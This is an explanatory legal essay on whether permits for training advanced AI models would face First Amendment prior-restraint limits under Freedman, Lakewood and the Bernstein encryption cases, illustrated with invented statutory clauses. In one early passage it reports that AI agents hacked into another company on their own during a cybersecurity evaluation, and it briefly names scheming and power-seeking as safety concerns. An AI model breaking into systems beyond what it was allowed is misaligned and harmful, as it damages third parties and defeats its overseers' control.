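# Licensing AI Training Under the First Amendment: Freedman, Lakewood and the Rules for Speech Permits

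## What a training permit is and where the speech-licensing rules come from

A training permit is a government permission that a developer would need before training an advanced AI model, much as a utility needs a construction permit before it builds a nuclear reactor. Some proposals would require such permits, while others would ban the largest training runs and allow a few by exemption. Permit rules cause little constitutional trouble in most industries, but AI models produce text, and people use them to speak and to learn. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts have developed special rules for permits that control speech. Many of those rules come from the US Supreme Court's decisions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a film, and *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), about newspaper vending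 boxes.

### Training, weights and the compute threshold

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides the making of an advanced model into three stages, any of which a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model, and putting it into use. The hardware is typically a cluster of thousands of specialized chips. Training starts with a model made of random numbers, which can do nothing useful. For a language model, the software takes a passage of text, has the model predict the next word, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. The final numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves. They are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model.

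A law aimed only at the biggest models needs some way of picking them out, and the usual one is a compute threshold: a line, counted in arithmetic operations used for training, above which the rule applies. A common rule of thumb puts the count at about six operations per weight for each word-piece of training text, two to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. So a model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion word-pieces, takes roughly

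6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just over 10²⁶, the threshold for reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. A compute threshold appeals to drafters because a developer can do this calculation before the run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less compute.

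Smith's argument for licensing training, and not only release, is that a cluster with poor security could train a powerful model that a rival country then steals. A license that applies only at release would come too late to prevent this. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that governments tend to regulate after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that society could recover in the same way from a disaster caused by a system more intelligent than people, so they would have developers argue, before development begins, that a model will be safe enough to release. Harm can also occur during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company on their own (Broadband Breakfast, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026). METR, an independent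 evaluator, investigated and traced the break-in to a cybersecurity evaluation.

These reasons don't all support the same law. Theft and runaway tests are reasons for security rules during training, which a legislature could enforce with inspections and fines without requiring anyone to ask permission. The argument for requiring permission is that some harms are irreversible, because a fine can't bring back stolen weights. But an official who has to judge a model before it exists has very little evidence to use. Smith, who favors licensing, concedes that the science of evaluating AI is in its infancy and that even leading developers find new capabilities after training ends. An agency trying to predict whether the next model will be safe will be tempted to look at the outputs and behavior of the developer's last model, which raises free-speech problems.

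### Three model clauses

How much First Amendment trouble a permit law faces depends on its wording. The three clauses below are invented examples of how a legislature might write one. In each, a "covered training run" is one that uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

The checklist permit:

> No person may begin a covered training run without a permit. The Agency must issue the permit when the applicant files documents showing that it has (a) installed the security controls in Schedule 1 and (b) adopted the incident-reporting plan in Schedule 2.

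The evaluation permit:

> No person shall begin a covered training run without a permit. The Agency shall issue the permit only if it finds that the planned model will be safe. In making that finding the Agency shall study the outputs and conduct of the applicant's earlier models.

The ban with exemptions:

> No person shall begin a covered training run. This section does not apply to a system that only forecasts weather or only predicts the structure of molecules. The Secretary may waive this section for any other system if the Secretary considers a waiver to be in the public interest.

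For a checklist permit, an official compares a file with a list. The evaluation permit requires the official to judge what is "safe", a term the clause never defines. The last sentence of the ban lets one person decide who may train, even though the ban looks like the strictest of the three clauses. None of the clauses specifies how long the official may take, who bears the burden of proof, or when a court can review the decision.

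### Why American law distrusts permission in advance

A prior restraint is a government order or permit rule that stops expression before it happens. Libel judgments and obscenity prosecutions, by contrast, punish expression afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, in which a statute or a judge's order prohibits publication, from administrative ones, in which the speaker needs a license. Courts almost never allow the classic kind. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing classified Defense Department research, and lost. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a phrase from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion.

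Suspicion of licensing is older than the Constitution. England's Printing Act of 1662 made every printer obtain a license and submit each work to an official, who could suppress whatever he found heretical or seditious. Such schemes had disappeared from England and the American colonies by the 1720s. American lawyers of the founding period learned from the *Commentaries* of the English jurist William Blackstone, who defined liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication but accepted punishment after it.

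Modern courts limit punishment for speech far more than Blackstone did, but they still treat advance permission as the greater danger, mostly for practical reasons. In *Freedman*, Justice Brennan pointed out that a prosecutor has to act first in an obscenity case, while under a censorship law the exhibitor does. Because a censor's job is to censor, he is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would. If going to court is slow or expensive, the censor's decision becomes final in practice. Maryland's record supported this. Its highest court had overturned the film board in every reported case, but exhibitors who could not afford to litigate never reached that court.

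Not every permit requirement is unlawful, and cities license parades, for example. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the cases established the general rule that a permit system is valid if the issuing official may consider only the time, place and manner of the speech. Film censors plainly considered more than that, and *Freedman* set out what a state had to do to keep them.

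### A film that would have passed

Maryland made it an offense to show any film that its State Board of Censors had not approved. The board licensed films that were "moral and proper" and refused those it judged obscene, or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime. Freedman wanted to challenge the law, so he showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to the board. The state convicted him, although it conceded that the film met its standards and would have received a license.

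Four years earlier, in a case from Chicago, the Court had ruled that requiring exhibitors to submit films in advance is not always unconstitutional. Freedman accepted that ruling and challenged the licensing procedure instead. The statute set no deadline for the board's decision. If the board refused a license, the exhibitor had to go to court himself and could not show the film until he won. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months and the exhibitor's final win came after six.

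The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may require exhibitors to submit films to a censor only under three procedural safeguards:

- The censor bears the burden of proving that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
- Within a specified brief period the censor must either issue the license or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing state of affairs, for the shortest fixed period compatible with sound judging.
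- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of these. The Court left the state free to keep its board if it fixed the procedure. The Court declined to rule on several other complaints, including one that the law unfairly exempted certain classes of exhibitors.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed that the conviction should be reversed but considered the safeguards irrelevant because he would have allowed no film censorship at all, "no matter how speedy or prolonged". That position never became law. Because the majority allowed censorship with safeguards, a government today can argue that a permit scheme with those safeguards is constitutional even if it controls speech.

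The Court also let Freedman challenge the scheme although he had never applied for a license. Ordinarily, a person must apply for a license and see what happens before challenging the licensing law. In 1905, for example, the Court upheld a New Yorker's conviction for selling milk without a permit. He argued that the city's board had arbitrary power to choose who could sell, but he lost because he had not shown that the board had abused that power against him. A speaker, by contrast, may bring a facial challenge, which is a suit against the law as written, without first applying for a permit.

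### Newspaper boxes in Lakewood

Until 1983, Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, Ohio, banned all private structures on public property, so it refused to let the Plain Dealer, a newspaper, put coin-operated newsracks on its sidewalks. The newspaper sued, and a federal trial court struck down the ban but gave the city time to write a new law.

The new ordinance let the mayor grant or deny one-year newsrack permits. If he refused, he had to state his reasons, but the ordinance did not limit what they could be. If he agreed, the newspaper needed design approval from the city's architectural board and $100,000 of liability insurance, and it had to accept any other terms "deemed necessary and reasonable by the Mayor". The newspaper did not apply, and instead changed its lawsuit into a facial challenge to the ordinance. It lost at trial and won on appeal.

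In June 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by four votes to three, with Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy taking no part. Justice Brennan, who had written *Freedman* 23 years earlier, wrote for the majority. The Court struck down the mayor's open-ended power to refuse permits and add conditions, and sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the rest of the ordinance could stand without those parts. The flaw was unbridled discretion, meaning power to grant or refuse a permit without binding standards that a court can check. The newspaper did not have to show that the mayor had misused this power. A paper that needs his signature every year may go easy on him at election time, and no court will see the articles it decided not to print. If he does refuse a permit out of spite, that will be hard to prove in court without a written standard to judge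 his decision against.

Justice White's dissent accepted that speakers can sometimes sue without applying for a permit. But he would have limited that privilege to laws that license an activity the First Amendment protects, and he did not think anyone had a constitutional right to install a newsrack on a city sidewalk. Nearly the same disagreement arises over AI training. If the speech rules cover training, a developer can sue over the evaluation permit without applying for it; otherwise it must apply first, like the milk seller.

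### Where AI training stands, and what a drafter has to settle

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on a permit for AI training. In the closest pending disputes, plaintiffs are asking judges to stop development directly. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported such a request against OpenAI in September. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) said Florida wants a temporary injunction against building new models without independent guardrails. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November four nonprofits, relying on California's unfair competition law, asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. If a judge granted either request, the restriction would come from a court order, not a licensing agency, so any free-speech objection would concern the classic kind of prior restraint.

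Other AI cases are less relevant to training permits. Minnesota bans technology that "nudifies" images of people, and a federal judge refused to block the ban, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The law is now before a federal appeals court. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) expects the court to rule on what state of mind makes an AI company liable. That ruling would not decide whether a state may require permission to train AI.

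Without a ruling, drafters have to rely on analogy and commentators. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, treats weights mainly as instructions for machines, unlike the source code that programmers use to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher likewise think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also finds the status of weights unclear and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. Doing so would add little work under the checklist permit, since an agency can quickly compare documents with a list. It would add much more under the evaluation permit, where the agency might have to prove, on a short deadline, that a model nobody has built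 yet would be unsafe.

A drafter, or a judge reading the drafter's work, should take the questions in this order, since a "no" to the first makes most of the others unnecessary:

1. Does the permit count as a license to speak? Under *Lakewood*'s nexus test, that depends on whether the law is tied closely enough to expression to create a real risk of censorship.
2. If it does count, which safeguards does it need? The answer may differ between a content-based rule, which depends on what someone says, and a content-neutral one, which applies whatever they say.
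3. Do the written standards bind the official tightly enough for a court to check a refusal?
4. How long may the agency take, who has to prove what, and how soon must a court decide?
5. If the law bans training outright, do its exemptions and waivers turn it back into a permit system?

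## Deciding whether a training permit counts as a speech license

An AI developer that objects to a training permit would want to sue without first applying for one, as the Lakewood newspaper did. The New York milk seller could not do that. The nexus test determines whether the developer can. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this test in *Lakewood* to separate permit laws that threaten speech from the many that don't.

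### The nexus test

The Court saw two dangers in the mayor's power: speakers might censor themselves, and the mayor might punish them without anyone being able to prove it. A speaker may bring a facial challenge when a permit law creates these dangers to a significant degree. The law must give an official substantial power to discriminate against speech or speakers he dislikes. It must also have what the majority called a "close enough nexus" to expression or to "conduct commonly associated with expression". Without the nexus requirement, a newspaper could challenge any law that gave an official some discretion, and the majority said it may not.

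"Conduct commonly associated with expression" is a broad phrase. The newsrack permit qualified even though fixing a metal box to a sidewalk communicates nothing. The majority took the relevant activity to be circulating newspapers, and refused to define it more narrowly as placing boxes on city land. It reasoned that defining activities that narrowly would turn the right to parade into a right to parade anywhere in the city at any hour. Because nobody has such a right, a mayor's unlimited power over evening parades would then escape a facial challenge.

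The U.S. Supreme Court found that two features of Lakewood's ordinance justified the challenge "at least in combination", leaving open whether either would have been enough alone. One was that the newspaper had to apply every year. A mayor deciding on next year's permit can read last year's articles and guess what the newspaper will publish, and the publisher knows this. The Court considered this a less direct threat than Maryland's film board, whose members watched the film they were licensing, but still serious enough to warrant concern.

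The other feature was that the ordinance applied only to newsracks. Such a law puts an official in charge of reviewing speech, or conduct closely associated with it, and the Court expected that official to develop an "expertise" that favors censorship. The Court gave the licensing of printers as a historical example.

The majority contrasted this with building permits. A city could use a building permit against an unpopular newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but it would seldom have the chance. If it did, a court could compare its treatment of the newspaper with its treatment of everyone else who wanted to build something. The newspaper therefore can't challenge the permit law until it can allege actual misuse.

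The majority also contrasted newsracks with soda machines. A mayor may refuse a vendor a soda machine because of the vendor's political opinions. That would punish him for things he says elsewhere. But it wouldn't directly stop him from saying them, because the machine only sells drinks, while refusing a newsrack keeps newspapers from readers.

### Justice White's objections

Justice White, joined in dissent by Justices Stevens and O'Connor, started from the ordinary rule for business licenses. Under that rule, courts do not presume that officials will abuse their discretion, and they prefer to judge a law on the facts of an actual refusal. Courts had applied this rule to milk, coal mines and railroads.

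His narrow exception for protected speech covered licenses for leafleting or showing films, and it would have covered a license required of every store that sold newspapers. It did not cover a license for a newsrack on a city sidewalk, because he saw no more right to put a newsrack there than to build a bookshop. If the mayor refused a permit because of a paper's politics, the paper could still sue over that refusal.

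White also thought the nexus test would be hard to apply, and he gave good examples. A man whose whole income comes from one soda machine has more reason to avoid criticizing the mayor than the Plain Dealer does. Lakewood had a second ordinance, which gave the city council unlimited discretion over every other kind of structure on public property. If the city repealed the newsrack ordinance and let the general one cover newsracks too, newspapers would face even more arbitrary power, yet the law would seem to pass the majority's test because it was general. White complained that a discretionary law would become safer the more activities it covered.

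The majority never really answered this last point, which matters for AI. A compute threshold looks like a general law because it covers both weather models and chatbots, but a developer's lawyer will argue that it isn't broad in practice.

### Applying the test to the two permits

The checklist permit and the evaluation permit are both required for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each covers only one run. A developer that trains a new flagship model every year will have to apply every year, just as the Plain Dealer would have. Considering only the need to reapply, both permits resemble the newsrack ordinance.

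But repetition worried the Court because it lets an official judge applicants by what they have already said, and the two permits differ greatly on this point. Under the checklist permit, the agency "must issue" the permit once the documents show the listed security controls and the reporting plan. The file does not include whether the developer's last model insulted the President, and an official who refused the permit for that reason would have to justify the refusal despite a complete set of documents.

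The clause still leaves some room for abuse because someone has to decide whether a document shows that a control is in place. It also sets no deadline, so an official could punish a developer by delaying its application. The U.S. Supreme Court raised a similar objection in Lakewood, where an application could sit before the city council indefinitely. A drafter can fix both problems without changing the permit's purpose.

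The evaluation clause requires the agency to study what the developer's earlier models produced when it decides whether to grant a permit. Lakewood's ordinance did not mention the newspaper's articles, and the fear was that the mayor would consider them anyway. If one of the developer's models had criticized the administration's vaccine policy when users asked about it, nothing in the clause would stop an official from calling that unsafe. Anticipating this, the developer could train its next model to avoid the subject. The agency would then not have refused a permit, so a court would have no decision to review.

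That is the self-censorship the Court described, and a training permit is arguably closer to *Freedman* than the newsrack permits were. The agency can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so the legislature would require it to examine the closest available substitute.

A defender of the evaluation permit would reply that the agency is interested in what models do, not in their opinions. Mark and Scher make this argument about safety tests in general. (These views come from the first version of their paper, dated September 2025, which calls licensing "approval regulation". The second version is worded differently.) They see such tests as a way to contain conduct like scheming, power-seeking and the use of dangerous skills. Their example of real censorship is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that responds with a request to change the subject when a user brings up the Tiananmen Square protests.

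They also concede that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw. Today's language models produce almost only text, which a person reads or software converts into an action such as a web search. Mark and Scher also cite research suggesting that safety training can have the side effect of worsening a model's political biases. A drafter could reduce the problem by limiting the agency to named abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. The model clause instead directs the agency to study "outputs and conduct" without limit.

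The threshold counts arithmetic operations, so a training run on hymns and one on pornography need the same permit. This seems to be the drafter's best evidence that the law does not aim at expression, but it is weaker than it looks, because the permit requirement in Lakewood also applied regardless of content. Any newspaper that wanted a box on a city sidewalk needed a permit, whatever it printed. Similarly, a law that licensed only printing presses capable of a million pages a day would still be a licensing law for printers, even though it took no account of what they printed.

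Breadth could help the drafter if the permit covers many kinds of models in practice. If training runs above 10²⁶ operations regularly produced models for weather forecasting and molecular design as well as chatbots, a court could check whether the agency treated chatbot makers worse than other developers, just as it can compare the treatment of a printing plant with that of a shoe factory. But if nearly every run of that size produces a language model, and only a few companies can afford one, the court has very little to compare. A legislature that wants to rely on breadth should gather evidence about who exceeds the threshold and what they make. It should also be careful about exempting scientific models, because that would leave a narrower and more expressive group of models under the permit.

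The soda machine comparison answers one complaint about the permits, but it doesn't fully justify either one. A developer's chief executive who attacks the agency in the press and fears retaliation is in the position of the soda vendor, whose opinions have nothing to do with his product. But a language model's product is words, so refusing permission to train one directly prevents whatever it would have written.

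The evaluation permit is therefore a likely candidate for a facial challenge, provided that a court finds some protected expression in or behind a model's outputs. The checklist permit is much safer. It mostly covers people in the business of building models that generate language, which helps a challenger show a nexus to expression. But the test also requires that officials have the power to treat an applicant worse because of its model's outputs, and the checklist gives them little such power.

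### A film board or a building department

The *Lakewood* majority was worried about officials who specialize in reviewing *speech*, or conduct close to it, so specialization alone would not make a new AI agency resemble a film board. Mark and Scher compare AI licensing with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft's design and separately approves a manufacturer to make copies, and with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another license to run it. Both agencies are highly specialized, but nobody calls them censors.

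Whether a training permit counts as a speech license therefore depends on what the agency's staff would do. Under the checklist permit, they would be security engineers checking who can enter the data center and who can copy the weights. If they became overzealous, developers would have to spend too much on security. Such an agency would be close to a building department, even though it would inspect only one industry's buildings.

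Under the evaluation permit, the staff would spend much of their time reading model outputs and deciding which passages were alarming. They might start with computer break-ins and pathogens, but their job would be to find danger in text, and an official would get in far more trouble for approving a model that later caused harm than for refusing a harmless one. The film censors had a similar incentive.

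The agency might also want to see more than a model's outputs. Some developers write documents that set out the values they want a model to have, and officials would ask for these to help predict how the next model will behave. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, considers these documents the point where alignment work has the most leverage, and warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. An agency that withheld a permit until the developer rewrote its document would be editing a text about what a model may say, which building departments don't do when they issue permits.

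A legislature could avoid some of this by having one office issue training permits based on security documents and another test finished models, with no say over permits. The testers could still read everything, and the developer would have less reason to fear losing permission to train again because of an unpopular answer.

### Whether there is expression to protect

This all assumes that some protected expression is connected to a training run, which commentators dispute. Most of them argue over whether weights or outputs are protected speech. That question is closer to the one Justice White asked than to the majority's. The majority struck down the permit power over newsracks even though a newsrack isn't speech. To defeat a facial challenge under *Lakewood*, a government would have to show that training isn't even *commonly associated* with expression, and the outputs matter more to that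 showing than the weights do.

Rozenshtein has a strong case that the weights themselves are not speech. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a small model, but even an expert learns nothing by reading the list of numbers it produces. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows, however, that users may have rights of their own. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the game's machine code is unprotected. He thinks restrictions on sharing weights rarely raise this problem, since most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. That answer doesn't work for training, because if an agency refuses permission to train a model, nobody can use it over the internet either.

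Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and teach in graduate courses. They doubt that it protects weights, which they compare to machine code, because an appeals court left machine code out of its ruling on encryption software in *Bernstein*. Protection for the algorithms does little to establish a nexus, since a training permit leaves engineers free to publish and teach their methods and restricts only running them on a very large cluster. Mark and Scher's view of outputs matters more. They expect courts to protect text that a person makes with a language model as an amplified form of that person's own speech. On that view, a training permit would control the production of a tool for speaking, much as a license for printers did. The paper was a fellowship project, and Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI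 Governance*, presents it as a starting point for future work.

Salib and Rozenshtein, with the law professor Doni Bloomfield, defended a California safety bill in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024). The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have made developers certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous abilities or else take precautions against their use. They argued that such a law regulates weights because of what they do, since weights generally express nothing. They thought the bill could fail if California rejected every certification unread or set standards nobody could meet, but they saw no reason to expect either. Courts give officials similar trust when they issue ordinary licenses, such as a milk license. But if a permit law meets the nexus test, the government can't rely on that trust. *Lakewood*'s majority refused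 to presume that the mayor would act in good faith, even though the trial court had found him ready to allow newsracks in the city's commercial areas.

Salib makes the best argument against any nexus to expression in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. A company that builds a chatbot doesn't know what the chatbot will say and often wouldn't agree with it, so the answer is no more the company's speech than a child's remark is her parents' speech. The answer isn't the user's speech either, because the user asked a question in order to hear something new. The model itself has no constitutional rights. If courts accept all this, a training permit differs from the newsrack permit in *Lakewood* because the chatbot's answers, unlike newspapers, are not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights.

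Two other parts of Salib's argument would help a challenger, however. He insists that effective safety rules must limit what AI systems are allowed to "say", so an agency that followed his advice would be reviewing outputs directly. He also accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to listening and to tools for speech, and his examples of such tools are radio waves and theaters. A law that let a mayor license theaters as he pleased would probably fail the nexus test, even though a theater is a tool for speech rather than speech itself. A language model that millions of people use for writing is not obviously further from expression than a theater.

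In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida doubted that a chatbot's answers are speech. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.ai over a teenager's suicide, and wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She relied on a question Justice Barrett had raised in 2024, whether a human being makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts are hateful. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her view.

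Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, thinks she was plainly wrong. He starts with the audience's rights. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that required a license to solicit workers to join a union, relying partly on the workers' right to hear the organizer. In 1965 it protected an American's right to receive a Chinese political magazine without first returning a postcard to the post office. These cases help a developer because the first involved a license and the second a foreign publication, but the speakers in both were human. No court has yet decided whether listeners' rights alone can supply the nexus for a permit law when the speaker is a machine.

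Barthold's second argument is that training a model is itself expression. A developer chooses what text the model learns from, what the training rewards, and what the model will refuse to do, and Barthold compares these choices to a newspaper editor's. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of posts as protected editing, although he admits that the passage was not strictly necessary to the ruling. If he is right, a state that requires a permit to train a language model is licensing editorial work. Although Barthold wants very strong protection for AI, he does not object to a state regulating an AI company's cybersecurity or energy use. He objects when the state regulates what the model says. That distinction is roughly the difference between the two permits.

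Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, would protect more. He treats a language model as an encoded collection of speech. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would describe the world very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He argues that the weights can encode speech even though nobody can read them, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either. He concludes that a law aimed at the size, development or release of language models must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A compute threshold is effectively a limit on size, so on his view even the checklist permit would be vulnerable when applied to a language model.

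This seems too strong. A CD reproduces a particular song that someone chose to record, while Paradis grants that language models generally don't convey discrete ideas the way a sentence does. And a rule about locks on a data center leaves the developer free to train on whichever transcripts it likes. His argument about choosing training data is much more convincing against an agency that looks at those choices. It also doesn't cover models of protein folding or the game of Go, which he assumes get only the protection that scientific data gets.

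Vagle advises adding First Amendment protections to a licensing law before this argument is settled. Facial challenges are a good reason to do so, because a developer that believes a permit law has the necessary nexus can sue before the agency has handled a single application. If the court agrees and finds that the law lets officials refuse whomever they like, it can strike down their power to refuse a permit to any applicant, as happened to Lakewood's mayor. Unneeded safeguards take some administrative time, but omitting necessary ones may mean there is no working permit system until the legislature passes another law.

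## What courts did with export licenses for encryption software

In the 1990s the federal government ran a permit system much like the ones now proposed for AI training. Anyone who wanted to send encryption software abroad or post it on the internet first needed a license from officials, who decided whether the export was consistent with national security interests. Programmers and professors sued, and judges disagreed over whether *Freedman* and *Lakewood* applied. One appeals panel held that they did and ruled against the government. The same court withdrew that opinion less than five months later, but lawyers still cite it widely.

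### Snuffle and the licensing rules

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only a person with the right key can read. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, described how Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, a procedure whose output reveals almost nothing about its input. The arms-export rules covered encryption software but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show that a hash function could be turned into an encryption system.

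Daniel Bernstein explained his encryption method, Snuffle, in a paper and in two programs that together filled fewer than four printed pages. The programs couldn't encrypt anything as he submitted them, because he had left out the hash function. The State Department nevertheless classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a license to export the paper, the programs, or a plain-English version of the programs. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, a few months after he sued.

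Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held in April 1996 that the programs were speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) ruled that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint because the rules set no deadline for licensing decisions, offered no prompt court review and did not require the government to defend a refusal in court. By then President Clinton had moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department. Bernstein added that department to his suit, and in August 1997 Patel ruled against its rules too.

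Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide it or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but no court could review the final decision. The same code printed on paper needed no license, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a scanner could easily read.

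### Why the Ninth Circuit panel found a prior restraint

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May 1999 a panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Fletcher followed the order used in *Lakewood*, considering first whether Bernstein could bring a facial challenge and then whether the rules were lawful.

The panel readily found that the rules gave officials too much discretion. It thought a standard of "national security and foreign policy interests" was barely better than no standard, and compared it with the "public interest" standard that the Supreme Court had called illusory in *Lakewood*. The government promised that its officials would not discriminate by content, but the panel gave that promise no weight because, under *Lakewood*, courts may not presume that officials will act in good faith.

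The nexus to expression was a harder question, and it depended on the kind of code Bernstein wanted to share. Programmers write source code in words and symbols that a trained person can read. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. Bernstein's programs were source code, and he filed statements from cryptographers who said they used source code to explain methods precisely and to check one another's work. Fletcher compared this with a mathematician's use of equations.

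The government did not seriously dispute any of that, but argued that the rules targeted what the code does and not the ideas in it. The panel answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, and that people write it partly for other people. More importantly, it reasoned that if any amount of function removed First Amendment protection, the government could license speech itself once computers could respond to spoken commands. This second argument is stronger now that people direct AI systems by talking to them, because a request to an AI agent is both a sentence and a command.

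The government also argued that its rules were a general law, like the building permits that *Lakewood* distinguished from newsrack permits. The panel disagreed because the rules expressly covered source code and regularly subjected scientists to a censor's review. It also had some evidence of self-censorship, which the Supreme Court in *Lakewood* had only predicted. Software vendors said in a 1996 National Research Council report that they were effectively at the mercy of the export regulators and so had good reason to keep their complaints private.

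After finding that Bernstein could sue, the panel held that the rules failed the *Freedman* test. Officials could avoid the 90-day limit by referring an application to the President, and a refused applicant could not go to court. Those two defects were enough to invalidate the rules, so the panel did not decide whether the government also had to start the court case itself. It also left open whether the rules were content-based, holding that a licensing system that gives officials this much discretion is open to challenge whatever its purpose.

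Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel took no position on object code. But the order it upheld was broader, because the department's definitions mixed source code with other products and technology, and the panel refused to rewrite them line by line. The order therefore covered all of these, though only for Bernstein's own publishing. A drafter could avoid this by putting language models in a separate section, which a court could strike down without affecting the rest, but that would weaken any argument that the law is general.

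Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use source code to communicate, but thought that most people who receive encryption code want to keep their messages secret. He called the code a building tool and concluded that exporting it is conduct not commonly associated with expression. Because the rules also covered encryption hardware and let articles containing source code circulate in print, Nelson considered them a general law that Bernstein could challenge only as applied to him.

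The majority replied that the government had put no evidence in the record that expressive use was rare. That was a fair answer on the evidence in that case, but it would not settle a case with better evidence. Nelson's view is also more convincing for a finished encryption product than for four pages of code that couldn't encrypt.

### What became of the opinion

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), Chief Judge Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges on September 30 and withdrew the panel's opinion. Judge Patel had put her injunction on hold during the appeal, so Bernstein's victory never took effect.

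The rehearing never took place. The government loosened the rules for published source code in January 2000, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein filed a new complaint in 2002, arguing that the rules were still too burdensome. His lawyers had already objected that he would have to notify two federal agencies whenever he published source code online, but not when he published it on paper.

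McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, reported that a Justice Department lawyer told Patel at an October 2002 hearing that the government would not use the rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research. By his account, she dismissed the suit in October 2003 and said Bernstein could return if he faced a concrete threat. The Clearinghouse also describes a dismissal, but dates it to July 2003 and says Bernstein lacked standing. Rozenshtein instead describes a settlement with the State Department. None of these accounts reports a new decision on whether the licensing rules violated the First Amendment.

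The panel opinion is therefore not binding, though lawyers can still cite its reasoning and judges do read it. The government changed its position three times during the suit, and an agency defending a training permit could likewise amend whichever clause a court seemed likely to strike down. Bernstein spent three years dealing with officials before he sued and eight more in court, which is longer than an AI developer that trains a new model every year can wait.

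### Junger and Karn

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license but would need one for an electronic version containing the covered code, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Junger never applied for a license and instead brought a facial challenge.

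Judge James Gwin rejected a prior restraint challenge to the export rules in 1998. He reasoned, in a passage Nelson quoted at length in the *Bernstein* dissent, that exporters nearly always send encryption code to transfer a function and seldom to communicate ideas. In this respect, he saw no difference between code that encrypts and a machine that encrypts, and the rules covered both. Gwin held that under *Lakewood*, an activity does not become subject to the prior restraint rules just because it is occasionally expressive.

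Gwin and Fletcher applied the same test and differed mostly over which people to consider. Gwin considered everyone who receives encryption code, most of whom only want to use it, while Fletcher considered cryptographers, who write it for one another. *Lakewood* gives little help in choosing between these approaches because it involved newsracks, and nearly everyone who takes a newspaper from one wants to read it.

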